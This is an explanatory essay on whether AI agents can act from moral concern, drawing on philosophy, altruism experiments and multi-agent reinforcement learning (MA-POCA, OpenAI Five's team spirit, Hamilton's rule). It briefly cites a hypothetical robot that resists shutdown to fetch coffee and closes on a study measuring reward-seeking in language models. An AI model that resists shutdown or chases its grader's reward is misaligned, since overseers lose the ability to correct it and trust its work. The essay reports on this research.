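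A single number also can't represent a moral consideration that was outweighed. Suppose someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise still counted for something, which is why an apology is in order. A reward that is simply positive for the rescue doesn't represent the promise at all. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer designs with several moral rewards, such as one by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks values in a fixed order. They criticize that design, though, because the order never changes, whereas a promise might outweigh someone's welfare in one situation and not in another.

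This is consistent with functionalism. A functionalist judges a part by the job it does, and can agree that the kindness reward doesn't do the job of kindness. A part's name may not match its job, so one can't learn whether an agent has moral concern by reading the names in its code.

### An agent that works with reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that derives obligations from facts. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It could knock people off the bridge, and anyone who has fallen into the water will drown unless the agent rescues them.

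A reasoning unit contains rules that link facts to obligations. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it ought not to push them off. When the agent can't meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one it follows. Other components then make the agent comply. One can block any move that would push someone off the bridge, and a separate network can learn by reinforcement how to carry out a rescue.

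The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge". If it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the agent adds the rule. In first tests, the agent learned its rules this way and acted on the obligations that followed from them.

Dargasz argues that this is better than a moral reward because a reward commits designers to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. A reward also hides how conflicts are settled, since whether an agent pushes one person off the bridge to save another would depend on the sizes of numbers that somebody chose. With explicit priorities, people can see what the agent took into account and correct it. However, a fixed priority gives the same answer whether the chance of saving the drowning person is 90% or 5%. Knoks and Slavkovik found much the same weakness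 in a fixed order of values.

The functionalist can point to a part of this agent that affects its behavior, because without the rule about drowning, the agent would deliver its package while someone drowned. But the rule responds to one fact from a short list, so a person having a heart attack on the riverbank would trigger nothing. The agent also doesn't weigh what it would lose by helping, because an obligation overrides the delivery. And the problem with labels reappears in the moral judge, which in Dargasz's prototype was itself a program that followed rules.

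A separate part for others' welfare is easier to inspect and repair, but also easier to switch off. But moral concern in people may well have no separate part, and a functionalist has no reason to require one in machines. A large network trained on the flooding room might spread its information about teammates across thousands of connections. The network still tracks them in the relevant sense if changing only how they were faring would reliably change what it did. A harder case for the functionalist is two agents that act alike in every possible situation when only one of them tracks anyone. The functionalist has to say that they differ morally, although nobody they dealt with could ever notice, and behaviorists see no point in such a difference.

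### Moral competence in language models

Language models make the question more pressing because they can discuss morality so well. In 2026, Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and other researchers published a paper in *Nature* about how to test them. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If a model was trained on most of the internet, its training data included the standard dilemmas and the experts' answers, so its good answers might be what Haas and colleagues call a facsimile of moral reasoning.

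They recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother, and varying each case in ways that should and shouldn't matter. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should take the party into account. Its answer shouldn't depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks that future ones might.

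The evidence so far is mixed. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research overview, describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models outperformed non-expert humans on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse than humans when the relevant features were mixed in with other details. The overview also describes a 2024 study of two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, in which the values the models endorsed in the abstract explained only 1–10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17–38% for people.

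Zhu and Lazar (2026) note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that recent research on models' moral competence has reached broadly pessimistic conclusions. In one of the most ambitious studies they discuss, researchers collected human-written rubrics for judging moral reasoning in 1,000 cases and measured leading models against them. Researchers can use such rubrics to check whether a model identifies the considerations that matter. But a functionalist also wants those considerations to guide action, and an agent could reason well about a case and then ignore its conclusions when it had a task to finish.

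*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes to expose facsimiles by questioning each step of a model's argument, on the theory that imitation should break down under challenge. It notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. For now, most evidence about a language model's inner organization therefore comes from its outputs, and a functionalist has to run roughly the same tests as a behaviorist.

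According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation and concern for others. A functionalist would reply that motivation and concern are also defined by what they do, so whether a model has them depends on what causes its actions. Critics who think no such state could amount to real concern need to explain what would be missing.

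## The view that the right motive is needed

On the motivational criterion, conduct is moral only if the agent acts for the right reason, however well it behaves and however closely it tracks the interests of others. A con artist, for example, pays close attention to what his victims feel and want, and for months he may treat them better than their own children do. His attention has many of the same effects as real concern, but he lacks the right motive because he is after their savings.

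### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known example in 1785, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (usually called the *Groundwork*). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else, because it is good for business. Kant accepts that the customers get honest service, but he thinks the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth because he acts only from self-interest.

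A behaviorist could test whether such honesty is reliable by watching how the shopkeeper treats a tourist who will never come back. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that the trouble with it would remain even if it were reliable. She imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to the right action. The shopkeeper would never cheat anyone there, but he would still act well only by accident, because what draws him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

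A shared team score creates an invisible hand of this kind. Getting teammates out of the flooding room raises the score, so an agent could save them in every game for reasons that have nothing to do with them. If Arpaly is right, that agent would earn no moral credit for saving them.

Kant's other, more controversial example is of people who enjoy making others happy, with no vanity or self-interest involved. He calls their conduct amiable and thinks it deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has true moral worth. He then imagines such a person so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. If this person still helps, simply because it is his duty, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time.

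Many readers find this cold. The philosopher Michael Stocker pointed out in 1976 that a hospital patient would be disappointed to learn that a friend had visited only out of duty. But Kant had reason to distrust sympathy, because it leads to the right action only if it happens to be well directed. Barbara Herman, a defender of Kant, gives the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and helps out of sympathy, though the stranger may be a thief.

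Kant's standard would exclude nearly every agent that learns by trial and error, because acting from duty requires having the idea of a moral law and respecting it. A Q-learning agent, for example, has no concept of a moral law. The standard would also exclude much of what people admire in one another.

### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly keeps Kant's verdict on the shopkeeper but drops the requirement that the agent think about duty. On her account, people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant recommended it. The two donations are equally good, but only the first person deserves much praise.

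Arpaly argues that a wish to do right isn't enough for moral worth. Her example is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he holds back because he wants to do the right thing. He acts from duty as he understands it, but Arpaly concludes that his restraint has no moral worth because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

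The wish to do right isn't necessary either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't do it, and concludes that he is a bad boy. If he is merely squeamish, he has done the right thing by accident. On the reading that interests Arpaly, Huck can't betray Jim because his time on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. Turning Jim in would be wrong because Jim is a person, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason.

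Julia Markovits defends a similar account. As Fearnley reports, she holds that an act has moral worth exactly when the reasons that move the agent are also the ones that morally justify the act. Fearnley would add a condition about what would have happened if things had been different. Other philosophers object that an act can match the right reasons and still be right only by accident, as Herman's museum case might suggest. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that some reasons are conditional. A stranger's struggle with a heavy load, for example, may be a reason to help only if the load isn't stolen. Someone moved by the struggle only on that condition wouldn't help a thief, so it is no accident when their help is right.

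These accounts make the motivational criterion much easier for a machine to meet. An agent in the flooding room would meet it by staying at the lever because its teammates were in danger, even if it had no concept of duty and no belief that it was doing right. The agents that Tennant and colleagues rewarded for "kindness" still fail, since nothing they learned refers to anyone's welfare. The agent that estimates each teammate's danger comes closer, but the shopkeeper also keeps track of what his customers want, so one would still have to find out what the agent uses those estimates for.

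### Concern for another and relief for oneself

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used the distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires to examine psychological egoism. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) defines egoism roughly as the thesis that all of a person's intentional actions are ultimately self-interested. If egoism is true, requiring ultimate concern for others would exclude people as well as machines.

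Even the most extreme sacrifice doesn't refute egoism. Batson and Shaw (1991) discuss people who died saving others, including one who gave up a place in a rescue craft. These people may have wanted to escape the guilt of letting others die, or hoped for admiration or a reward in the next life. They may also have misjudged the danger and never expected to die. Batson and Shaw admit that such explanations can seem cynical, but they think researchers have to consider them.

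C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist, spent much of his career looking for experiments that could distinguish these motives. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and an observer can stop the unpleasantness by helping or by leaving. As In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, people who only want relief from their own feelings should help less when leaving is easy. People who want the suffering to end should help just as much, because leaving does nothing for the person who suffers.

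In a study that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. The shocks were not real, and the footage was recorded. Elaine was clearly distressed, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining shocks. Some students could leave after the first two rounds if they refused, while others would have to watch the rest. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers told half of them that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own, and the other half that they were very different. The table gives the share who offered to take the shocks, with 11 students in each group.

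| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 91% | 82% |
| **Elaine seemed different** | 18% | 64% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped if they would otherwise have to watch, but few did if they could leave. We would expect this of people who mainly wanted to spare themselves distress. When she seemed similar, nearly everyone helped even if leaving was easy. This is evidence that empathy produces an ultimate desire for another's good, but it isn't conclusive. A student who leaves no longer has to watch Elaine but may still feel guilty, so the wish to avoid guilt could also explain why so many helped. Batson later ran other experiments to test explanations of this kind.

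The result is also less heartwarming than it first appears. A reader commenting on the blog post *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone* was distressed that helping rose from 18% to 91% just because Elaine seemed to share the student's values. Sincere concern for another can still depend on something morally irrelevant, as Ron's restraint does.

Sober and Wilson thought that experiments like Batson's could not rule out every form of egoism, so they turned to evolution. A parent who cares only about feeling good will help a child only if the child's trouble upsets the parent and the parent expects helping to bring relief. Help from a parent who directly wants the child to be well depends on fewer conditions, so natural selection should favor at least some direct concern. This argument remains in dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*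 lists a 2007 critique by Stephen Stich and a 2011 response by Armin Schulz. Stich objected that evolution could make an egoistic parent just as reliable by building in a firm belief that helping will benefit the parent.

Training by reward resembles natural selection in that it favors whatever produces the rewarded conduct. It could therefore favor direct concern too, but this is plausible only where concern is the simplest reliable way to produce that conduct. In a game with one lever, a habit of going to the lever when the water rises is simpler than caring about anyone.

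### What animals can do without reflection

The dispute about animals turns on how much thought a moral motive requires. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes chimpanzees that put an arm around the loser of a fight. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) he also discusses an experiment from 1964 in which rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain, but the chain also gave another monkey a shock. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve, so they were starving themselves. De Waal takes sympathy of this kind to be a building block of human morality, though he is reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. (The egoistic explanation is available here too, because a monkey that stops pulling also spares itself an unpleasant sight.)

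The philosopher Mark Rowlands goes further in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). He argues that an animal can act for a moral reason if it has an emotion that is about another's suffering and reliably responds to it. The animal doesn't have to know that suffering is bad or be able to examine its own motives. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral *subject*. He reserves moral *agent* for beings that are also responsible for what they do, so an animal can have good motives without being open to praise or blame.

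Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, published a reply to de Waal in the same book. She accepts that animals act with purpose and often out of affection. But people can also notice that they are inclined to do something, ask whether the inclination gives them a good reason to do it, and act on the answer. Korsgaard thinks morality begins with this ability, so a loving animal that lacks it is neither a moral agent nor an immoral one.

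If Rowlands is right, a learned policy could act from a moral motive without being able to reflect, but it would need something like an emotion about its teammates. Whether an estimate of danger could be an emotion depends on whether emotions have to be felt. Korsgaard's standard excludes the same policy because a network that goes straight from observation to action doesn't evaluate whether its action is justified. Language models do produce text about whether an action is justified, but a model would meet her standard only if that reasoning determined what it did. A model that wrote the justification after its action was already settled would not meet the standard.

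### Whether a machine could have a motive

Some philosophers think no current kind of machine could have a moral motive, however well it behaved. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this claim about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) summarizes and rejects the argument that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons even if their moral decisions were as good as humans', because the weapons can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

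Purves and his colleagues compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers. A racist might join the army to kill members of a group he hates, but obey the laws of war and shoot only legitimate targets. Most people would object to sending him, although he does nothing that a decent soldier wouldn't do. A sociopath who feels nothing about killing would also trouble them. A machine resembles the sociopath more than the racist. Acting for a reason seems to require either a belief and a desire or the attitude of treating some fact as counting in favor of an action, and they think a machine has none of these. They allow that this objection could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people.

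Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill*, replies that real soldiers don't always have good motives. He would prefer a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This is a sensible point about whom to send into battle, but it gives the machine no moral credit, because a machine can lack cruel motives without having kind ones. Likewise, the agent that dies at the lever isn't showing off, but that doesn't mean it has a good motive.

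Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's groceries whenever it detects that they are struggling. A person might do this because aching arms are unpleasant. Véliz argues that the robot has no such reason and is only following an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. When people consider an action, she argues, they imagine the pleasure or pain it may cause, and the memory of their own pain makes them flinch. Without any such experience, a machine's "values" are items on a list, possibly ranked by number. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor, but she thinks they must have felt some kind of pain to do so.

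Véliz also argues that rules can only substitute for moral reasons. A robot ordered never to make people cry would usually behave acceptably, but it would refuse to vaccinate children. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. As a claim about behavior, this now looks wrong, because people routinely change what a language model does by telling it why it should do something else. She could still insist that reasons don't motivate a model that feels nothing.

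Functionalists reply that a motive is itself a state defined by what it does. Semler (2025) develops this reply in detail in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. On a widely held theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and many desires, such as wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard, usually come with no particular feeling. Semler thinks a nonconscious agent would be acting for a moral reason if it wanted a stranger to be well off, believed that its help would achieve this, and helped for that reason.

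Semler also doubts that understanding pain requires having felt it. An agent could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. People understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine what it is like to be one. This example shows that moral understanding can extend well beyond one's own experience, but since everyone who worries about octopuses has felt some kind of pain, it doesn't show that such understanding is possible without any experience. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls the claim partly speculative, because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

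Semler also argues from the rejection of egoism. If people sometimes help others without aiming at any good feeling for themselves, then moral motivation doesn't depend on pursuing feelings, and a being without feelings might have it. But a feeling can be part of a motive without being its goal. A father worried about his daughter wants her to be safe, not to be rid of his worry, yet the worry is plausibly part of how he cares about her.

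Véliz and Semler could agree on everything a machine tracks, predicts and does, and still disagree about whether it acts for another's sake. Semler would ask what feeling could add to a machine that already had every capacity for moral thought and action. Véliz would answer that nothing matters to a being that can't feel. It seems no experiment can settle this, at least until someone has a reliable test for consciousness. The dispute makes no difference for small game-playing agents, because Semler requires moral concepts and an understanding of why acts are wrong, and these agents have neither.

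### Testing what an agent intends

Part of the question about motives can still be tested by experiment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what an agent intends to bring about. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed either way. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

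Suppose two teammates are in the flooding room. The team scores 10 for each teammate who escapes and 5 if the agent at the lever survives. Assume for now that the agent aims to maximize the team's score. If it stays at the lever, both teammates escape and it drowns. If it leaves, it survives and they drown.

| | Score if it stays | Score if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The game as it is | 20 | 5 |
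| The teammates are sure to escape | 20 | 25 |
| The agent is sure to drown | 20 | 0 |

Staying is worth 20. If its teammates were certain to escape anyway, leaving would be worth 25, which is at least as good, so the agent stays in order to get them out. If the agent were certain to die anyway, leaving would be worth 0, so it doesn't stay in order to die, and its death is a side effect. Ward and colleagues treat a case of arson the same way. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knowingly destroys Alice's car, but he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

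Alice may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, when no single one of these reasons would have been enough. The full definition therefore counts as intended everything in the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action as good if it produced them too. The newsletter Alice gets for donating isn't in the set, so she doesn't intend it. The definition also depends on what the agent believes, so someone who runs over a pedestrian without realizing that it is the uncle he plans to murder has not intentionally killed his uncle.

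Researchers usually can't read an agent's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behavior. One guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which agents get a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When other researchers later put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it kept running to the right. So it did not intend to get the coin, even though its training had rewarded it for doing so. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course. One could run the same test in the flooding room by wedging the gate open. If the agent still went to the lever and drowned, its teammates' escape was not its reason for going there.

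Passing this test wouldn't establish a good motive, because the definition counts means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. It intends to stay on, but only to get the coffee. To find out whether an agent wants its teammates to escape only for the score, an experimenter would have to provide the score without the escape, much as Batson gave his students relief without their helping Elaine. If the game awarded the full 20 points whether or not anyone got out, an agent that walked away would have been acting for the score. But an agent that stayed might not know that the scoring had changed. If its policy is frozen and it never observes the score, it will keep drowning for its teammates however many points the game awards, and this could easily be mistaken for concern for them.

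Language models can at least be told that something has changed. When a user asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But the same method gives an implausible result in another of their examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 had been trying to teach someone to make a bomb. More likely, the new sentence made GPT-4 recognize what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

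A change of wording can alter more than the one fact researchers meant to alter. Ward and colleagues also leave open how far language models are the consistent, goal-directed systems their definition assumes. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test wrote down reasons for helping one another. To check whether they acted on those reasons, researchers would have to rerun the situation with the stated goal already achieved, and word the change so that it gave the agents no other reason to behave differently.

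## Whether an agent trained on team reward gives anything up

Calling the drowning at the lever a sacrifice assumes that the agent gives something up, and the three views first differ on whether it does. In chess, giving away a queen to force checkmate is called a sacrifice, though it leaves the player no worse off. The same may be true of an agent that dies to raise its team's score. If its interest is its reward, and dying earns the most reward, then it has made the best move for itself.

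How much this argument proves depends on how an agent learns to die for its team, which is harder than it sounds.

### Learning from a reward that arrives after death

Suppose an agent dies at step 50 and its teammates escape at step 200. The agent's own record of the episode ends 150 steps before the reward arrives. Cohen and colleagues named this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem.

The older remedy keeps the dead agent in the game as a placeholder. The agent enters an *absorbing state* and stays there, whatever action it selects, until the whole group has finished. Its record runs to the end of the episode, so reward the team receives after the death can count towards the move that caused it.

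This works, but it is wasteful because the network that estimates the group's prospects needs an input for every agent that could ever be alive and has to learn to ignore the dead ones. Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem in which networks learned to average up to ten numbers. The more missing numbers were replaced with a filler value, the more examples the networks needed. A single placeholder also has to represent very different futures, since a dead agent's input is the same whether its team is about to escape or fail.

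Their own method, MA-POCA (Multi-Agent POsthumous Credit Assignment), doesn't use placeholders. During training, a network called the *critic* receives the observations of all the living agents and estimates how much reward the group will still earn. The critic uses attention, a technique that lets a network handle a varying number of inputs, so it can evaluate five agents at one step and four at the next.

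In the simplest version of the calculation, the value of an agent's last move is

r + γV

where r is the group's reward at the next step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the critic's estimate for the agents that are still alive. Suppose the group earns nothing at the moment of death, but the critic puts the survivors' prospects at 0.8. With γ at 0.99, the fatal move gets a value of about 0.79, although the agent that made it is gone. The full method blends versions of this calculation that wait one step, two steps, three steps and so on before relying on the critic.

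The survivors might have done just as well without the death, so the method also has to work out what the move contributed. For this it uses a *counterfactual baseline*, an idea from an earlier method called COMA. The *advantage* of a move is

A = Q(the move made) − Σ π(m) Q(m)

Here Q(m) is the group's expected reward if this agent makes move m while the others do what they actually did, π(m) is the probability that the agent picks m under its current policy, and the sum is over all the agent's possible moves.

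Take an agent that faces a dragon, runs into it 10% of the time and otherwise dodges. Running is worth 0.79 to the group and dodging 0.30. The baseline is 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.30, or about 0.35, so running has an advantage of 0.44 and dodging has one of −0.05. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely, and the agent runs into the dragon more and more often. By the time it does so nine times in ten, the baseline has risen to 0.74 and the advantage of running has shrunk to 0.05. (MA-POCA trains another network to estimate the baseline, which saves it from evaluating every possible move.)

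### The game in which one agent must die

The dragon comes from Dungeon Escape, the game that Cohen and colleagues built to test their method. Five agents share a room with three dragons. A green dragon carries the key to the door and walks slowly towards a portal, and the agents lose if it gets there. An agent can kill it only by running into it, which removes both from the game. A surviving teammate must then pick up the key and reach the door, while two pink dragons try to eat whichever agent is closest. If anyone gets out, the whole group receives a reward of 1.

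The researchers trained agents ten times with each of three methods. One was PPO, a standard method for single agents.

| Method | How later reward reaches the dead agent | Result in Dungeon Escape |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | It doesn't | Escape in roughly half of games |
| COMA | Through a placeholder | The best strategy, but slowly |
| MA-POCA | Through the survivors' estimated prospects | The best strategy, sooner and more consistently |

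The PPO agents could use a key once they saw one. They escaped about half the time because one of them bumped into the green dragon by accident. Their scores then fell as training went on, which suggested to Cohen and colleagues that the agents were learning to avoid the green dragon, possibly to be alive when the key dropped.

All the agents had the same team reward, but under PPO an agent that died killing the dragon got no credit for the escape, while its surviving teammates did. Each agent therefore did best if another one died, which is a volunteer's dilemma. Team rewards are meant to remove such dilemmas, and here that required a training method that could credit an agent for reward the team earned after its death.

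Agents also remove themselves in a second game, Baton Pass, though their leaving doesn't seem heroic. An agent collects an orb and presses a button, which creates a new orb and a new agent to collect it. Each orb earns the group 1 point, up to 20 orbs. Only the newest agent can collect orbs or press the button, so the older ones get in the way. They can leave through an exit zone, for which they receive neither reward nor penalty. Every agent still present reduces the group's reward by 0.000125 points per step, so one that stays for 1,000 steps reduces it by 0.125. MA-POCA clearly outperformed COMA here too. The training method handles leaving through an exit and being killed by a dragon in the same way, as a removal followed by reward for the agents that remain.

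### When a costly act pays

Whether training favors an act that lowers an agent's own reward depends on how it counts other agents' rewards. Suppose one agent in a team of five can give up 3 points to give each of its four teammates 2.

| What the agent's training reward counts | Value of the act |
|---|---|
| Its own points | −3 |
| The sum of the team's points | −3 + 4 × 2 = 5 |
| Its own points plus a fraction h of everyone else's | −3 + 8h |

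With the last kind of reward, the act increases the agent's reward if h is greater than 3/8. In every row, the agent loses 3 points in the game and the others gain a total of 8.

Biologists know this condition as *Hamilton's rule*, which William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that leads an animal to help others tends to spread if rb > c, where c is the helper's loss in reproduction, b is the total gain in reproduction for those it helps, and r is how closely they are related. If c = 3 and b = 8, helping full siblings (r = 1/2) meets the condition because rb = 4, but helping half-siblings (r = 1/4) does not because rb = 2. A summed team reward sets h to 1, which is the value of r for identical twins.

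With an h of 1, an agent may give up a lot for a small gain in the total reward. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives one player in a prisoner's dilemma a third option, "Sacrifice", which leaves that player worst off but produces the highest total. A player that maximizes only the total will choose it even if the total is barely higher than under mutual cooperation. In the experiment, a Q-learning agent switched to Sacrifice when the weight on the social part of its reward reached 0.9. Similarly, a summed reward would favor giving up 3 points in the example above even if each teammate gained only 0.76.

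OpenAI made the weighting adjustable in OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, where two teams of five "heroes" fight each other. OpenAI (2018) called the setting "team spirit". As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, a hero's final reward was

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

where τ, the team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the team's average is 5/5 = 1, so the act is worth 4τ − 3 to the agent and pays once τ exceeds 3/4. (This is the same threshold in another form. At τ = 3/4, a teammate's point counts exactly 3/8 as much as the agent's own.)

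OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. A hero that is still learning to fight gets a clearer lesson from its own results than from an average that includes four others. The change also made dying cheaper for the hero that died. The penalty for a death was 1 for that hero alone when τ was 0, but 0.2 for each member of the team when τ was 1. (Dota heroes come back to life after a delay.)

At full team spirit, no hero has a separate score that it could favor over the team's, and in the final system copies of the same network controlled all five heroes. Still, a professional commentator said in 2018 that the system felt like "five selfless players". OpenAI described team spirit as setting how much a hero "should care" about its own reward and the team's, which is another designer's label that suggests more than the mechanism contains.

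### Agents with relatives

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each learning agent a string of numbers as a made-up genotype and set h to the share of positions at which two agents' strings match. For 1111 and 1110, h is 3/4. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times its opponent's. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, so it increases the cooperator's reward if hb > c.

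In the first experiment, 64 Q-learning agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes, all played one another. Each agent could identify its opponent but couldn't see that opponent's genes, so it had to learn how to treat each one from experience. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents where h was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest. For example, if c is 1 and b is 2.5, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent should cooperate with an opponent that shares three of its six genes and defect against one that shares two. When agents received only their own payoffs as reward, they all defected.

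In the second experiment, agents had to treat every opponent the same way. They lived in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and were more likely to meet members of their own community than outsiders. Cooperation became more common as links between communities grew rarer and as the benefit grew relative to the cost. The inclusive reward increased cooperation here too, although some agents cooperated without it.

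An agent that helps a relative in these games loses payoff but gains reward. It has sacrificed something if we take payoff, rather than reward, to represent its interest, but we can't tell from its table of learned values which one we should use.

The loss is easier to identify in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025), because each simulated robot has its own destination. Costs are setbacks on the way there, and benefits are progress. Butler and Egerstedt replace genetic relatedness in Hamilton's rule with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own, which can be greater than 1. Two robots that try to swap places normally get stuck because they repel each other at close range. Under the rule, robots with equally important tasks find a way around each other. When one robot's task matters less, that robot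 backs away from its own goal and takes the longer detour.

In a simulation with eight robots, the researchers gave one task an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1. All the other robots changed course to avoid delaying the one with the most important task. Butler and Egerstedt also proved that, under certain assumptions, robots that follow the rule keep making progress as a group if each robot's progress is weighted by the importance of its task. A robot with a trivial task could therefore lose a lot of progress for the sake of a robot with an important one. The blue robot does give something up, but it didn't learn to do so, because the researchers built the rule into its controls as a constraint.

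### Parents that feed their young

Self-sacrifice can also appear without a reward function. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) filled a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants and up to 2,500 agents, each with its own small neural network. An agent used up energy by living and acting, gained 20 units by eating a plant, and died when its energy fell below zero. With at least 85 units, it could use 30 to produce a child, which inherited a slightly altered copy of its network. The agents learned nothing during their lives, whereas other researchers have combined evolution with learning from reward, for example to give agents motives for cleaning a shared river.

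An agent could also give a plant's worth of energy to the agent in front of it. It could see which agents were infants and which were its own offspring. Feeding a child gave the parent itself no energy or other advantage.

The researchers made life harder for infants by giving them less energy from each plant, or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. In worlds where being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life, agents fed one another more, and they gave more of the food to their own offspring than expected from how often they faced them. The benefit to infants explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale).

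Taylor-Davies and colleagues then removed the signal that told agents which infants were theirs, and the link between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they kept the signal but had infants appear at random locations, far from their parents. Much of the apparent preference for kin was therefore a tendency to feed whoever was nearby, because the nearest infant was often the agent's own.

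### Whether the agent's interest is its reward

A parent in this simulation that gives away its food is closer to starving. Evolution favored the habit because it kept the parent's descendants alive, but the parent still has less energy. Few people would deny that a human mother who goes hungry for her children loses something, even though natural selection favors maternal care. To say she loses nothing would confuse why she is disposed to care for them with what is good for her.

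The argument that an agent on team reward has nothing to sacrifice risks the same confusion, because it equates the agent's training reward with the agent's own good. It also makes sacrifice depend on how that reward was weighted. An act that loses an agent 3 points and gives others 8 would be a sacrifice if the agent was trained with h at 1/4 and a net gain if it was trained with h at 1/2, even if both agents ended up with identical networks.

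Reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, whether or not that processing involves any idea of reward. In Dungeon Escape, the reward comes after an agent runs into something green, after a key drops and after a teammate reaches the door. Training favors an agent that pursues any one of these, as long as doing so gets the team out. So we can't tell from the team score which of them, if any, the trained agent is pursuing.

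Trained agents may sometimes pursue reward. Language models are exposed to text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen a tendency to think about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who prefer one style of code and users or developers who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed graders prefer, the model is following what it believes earns reward.

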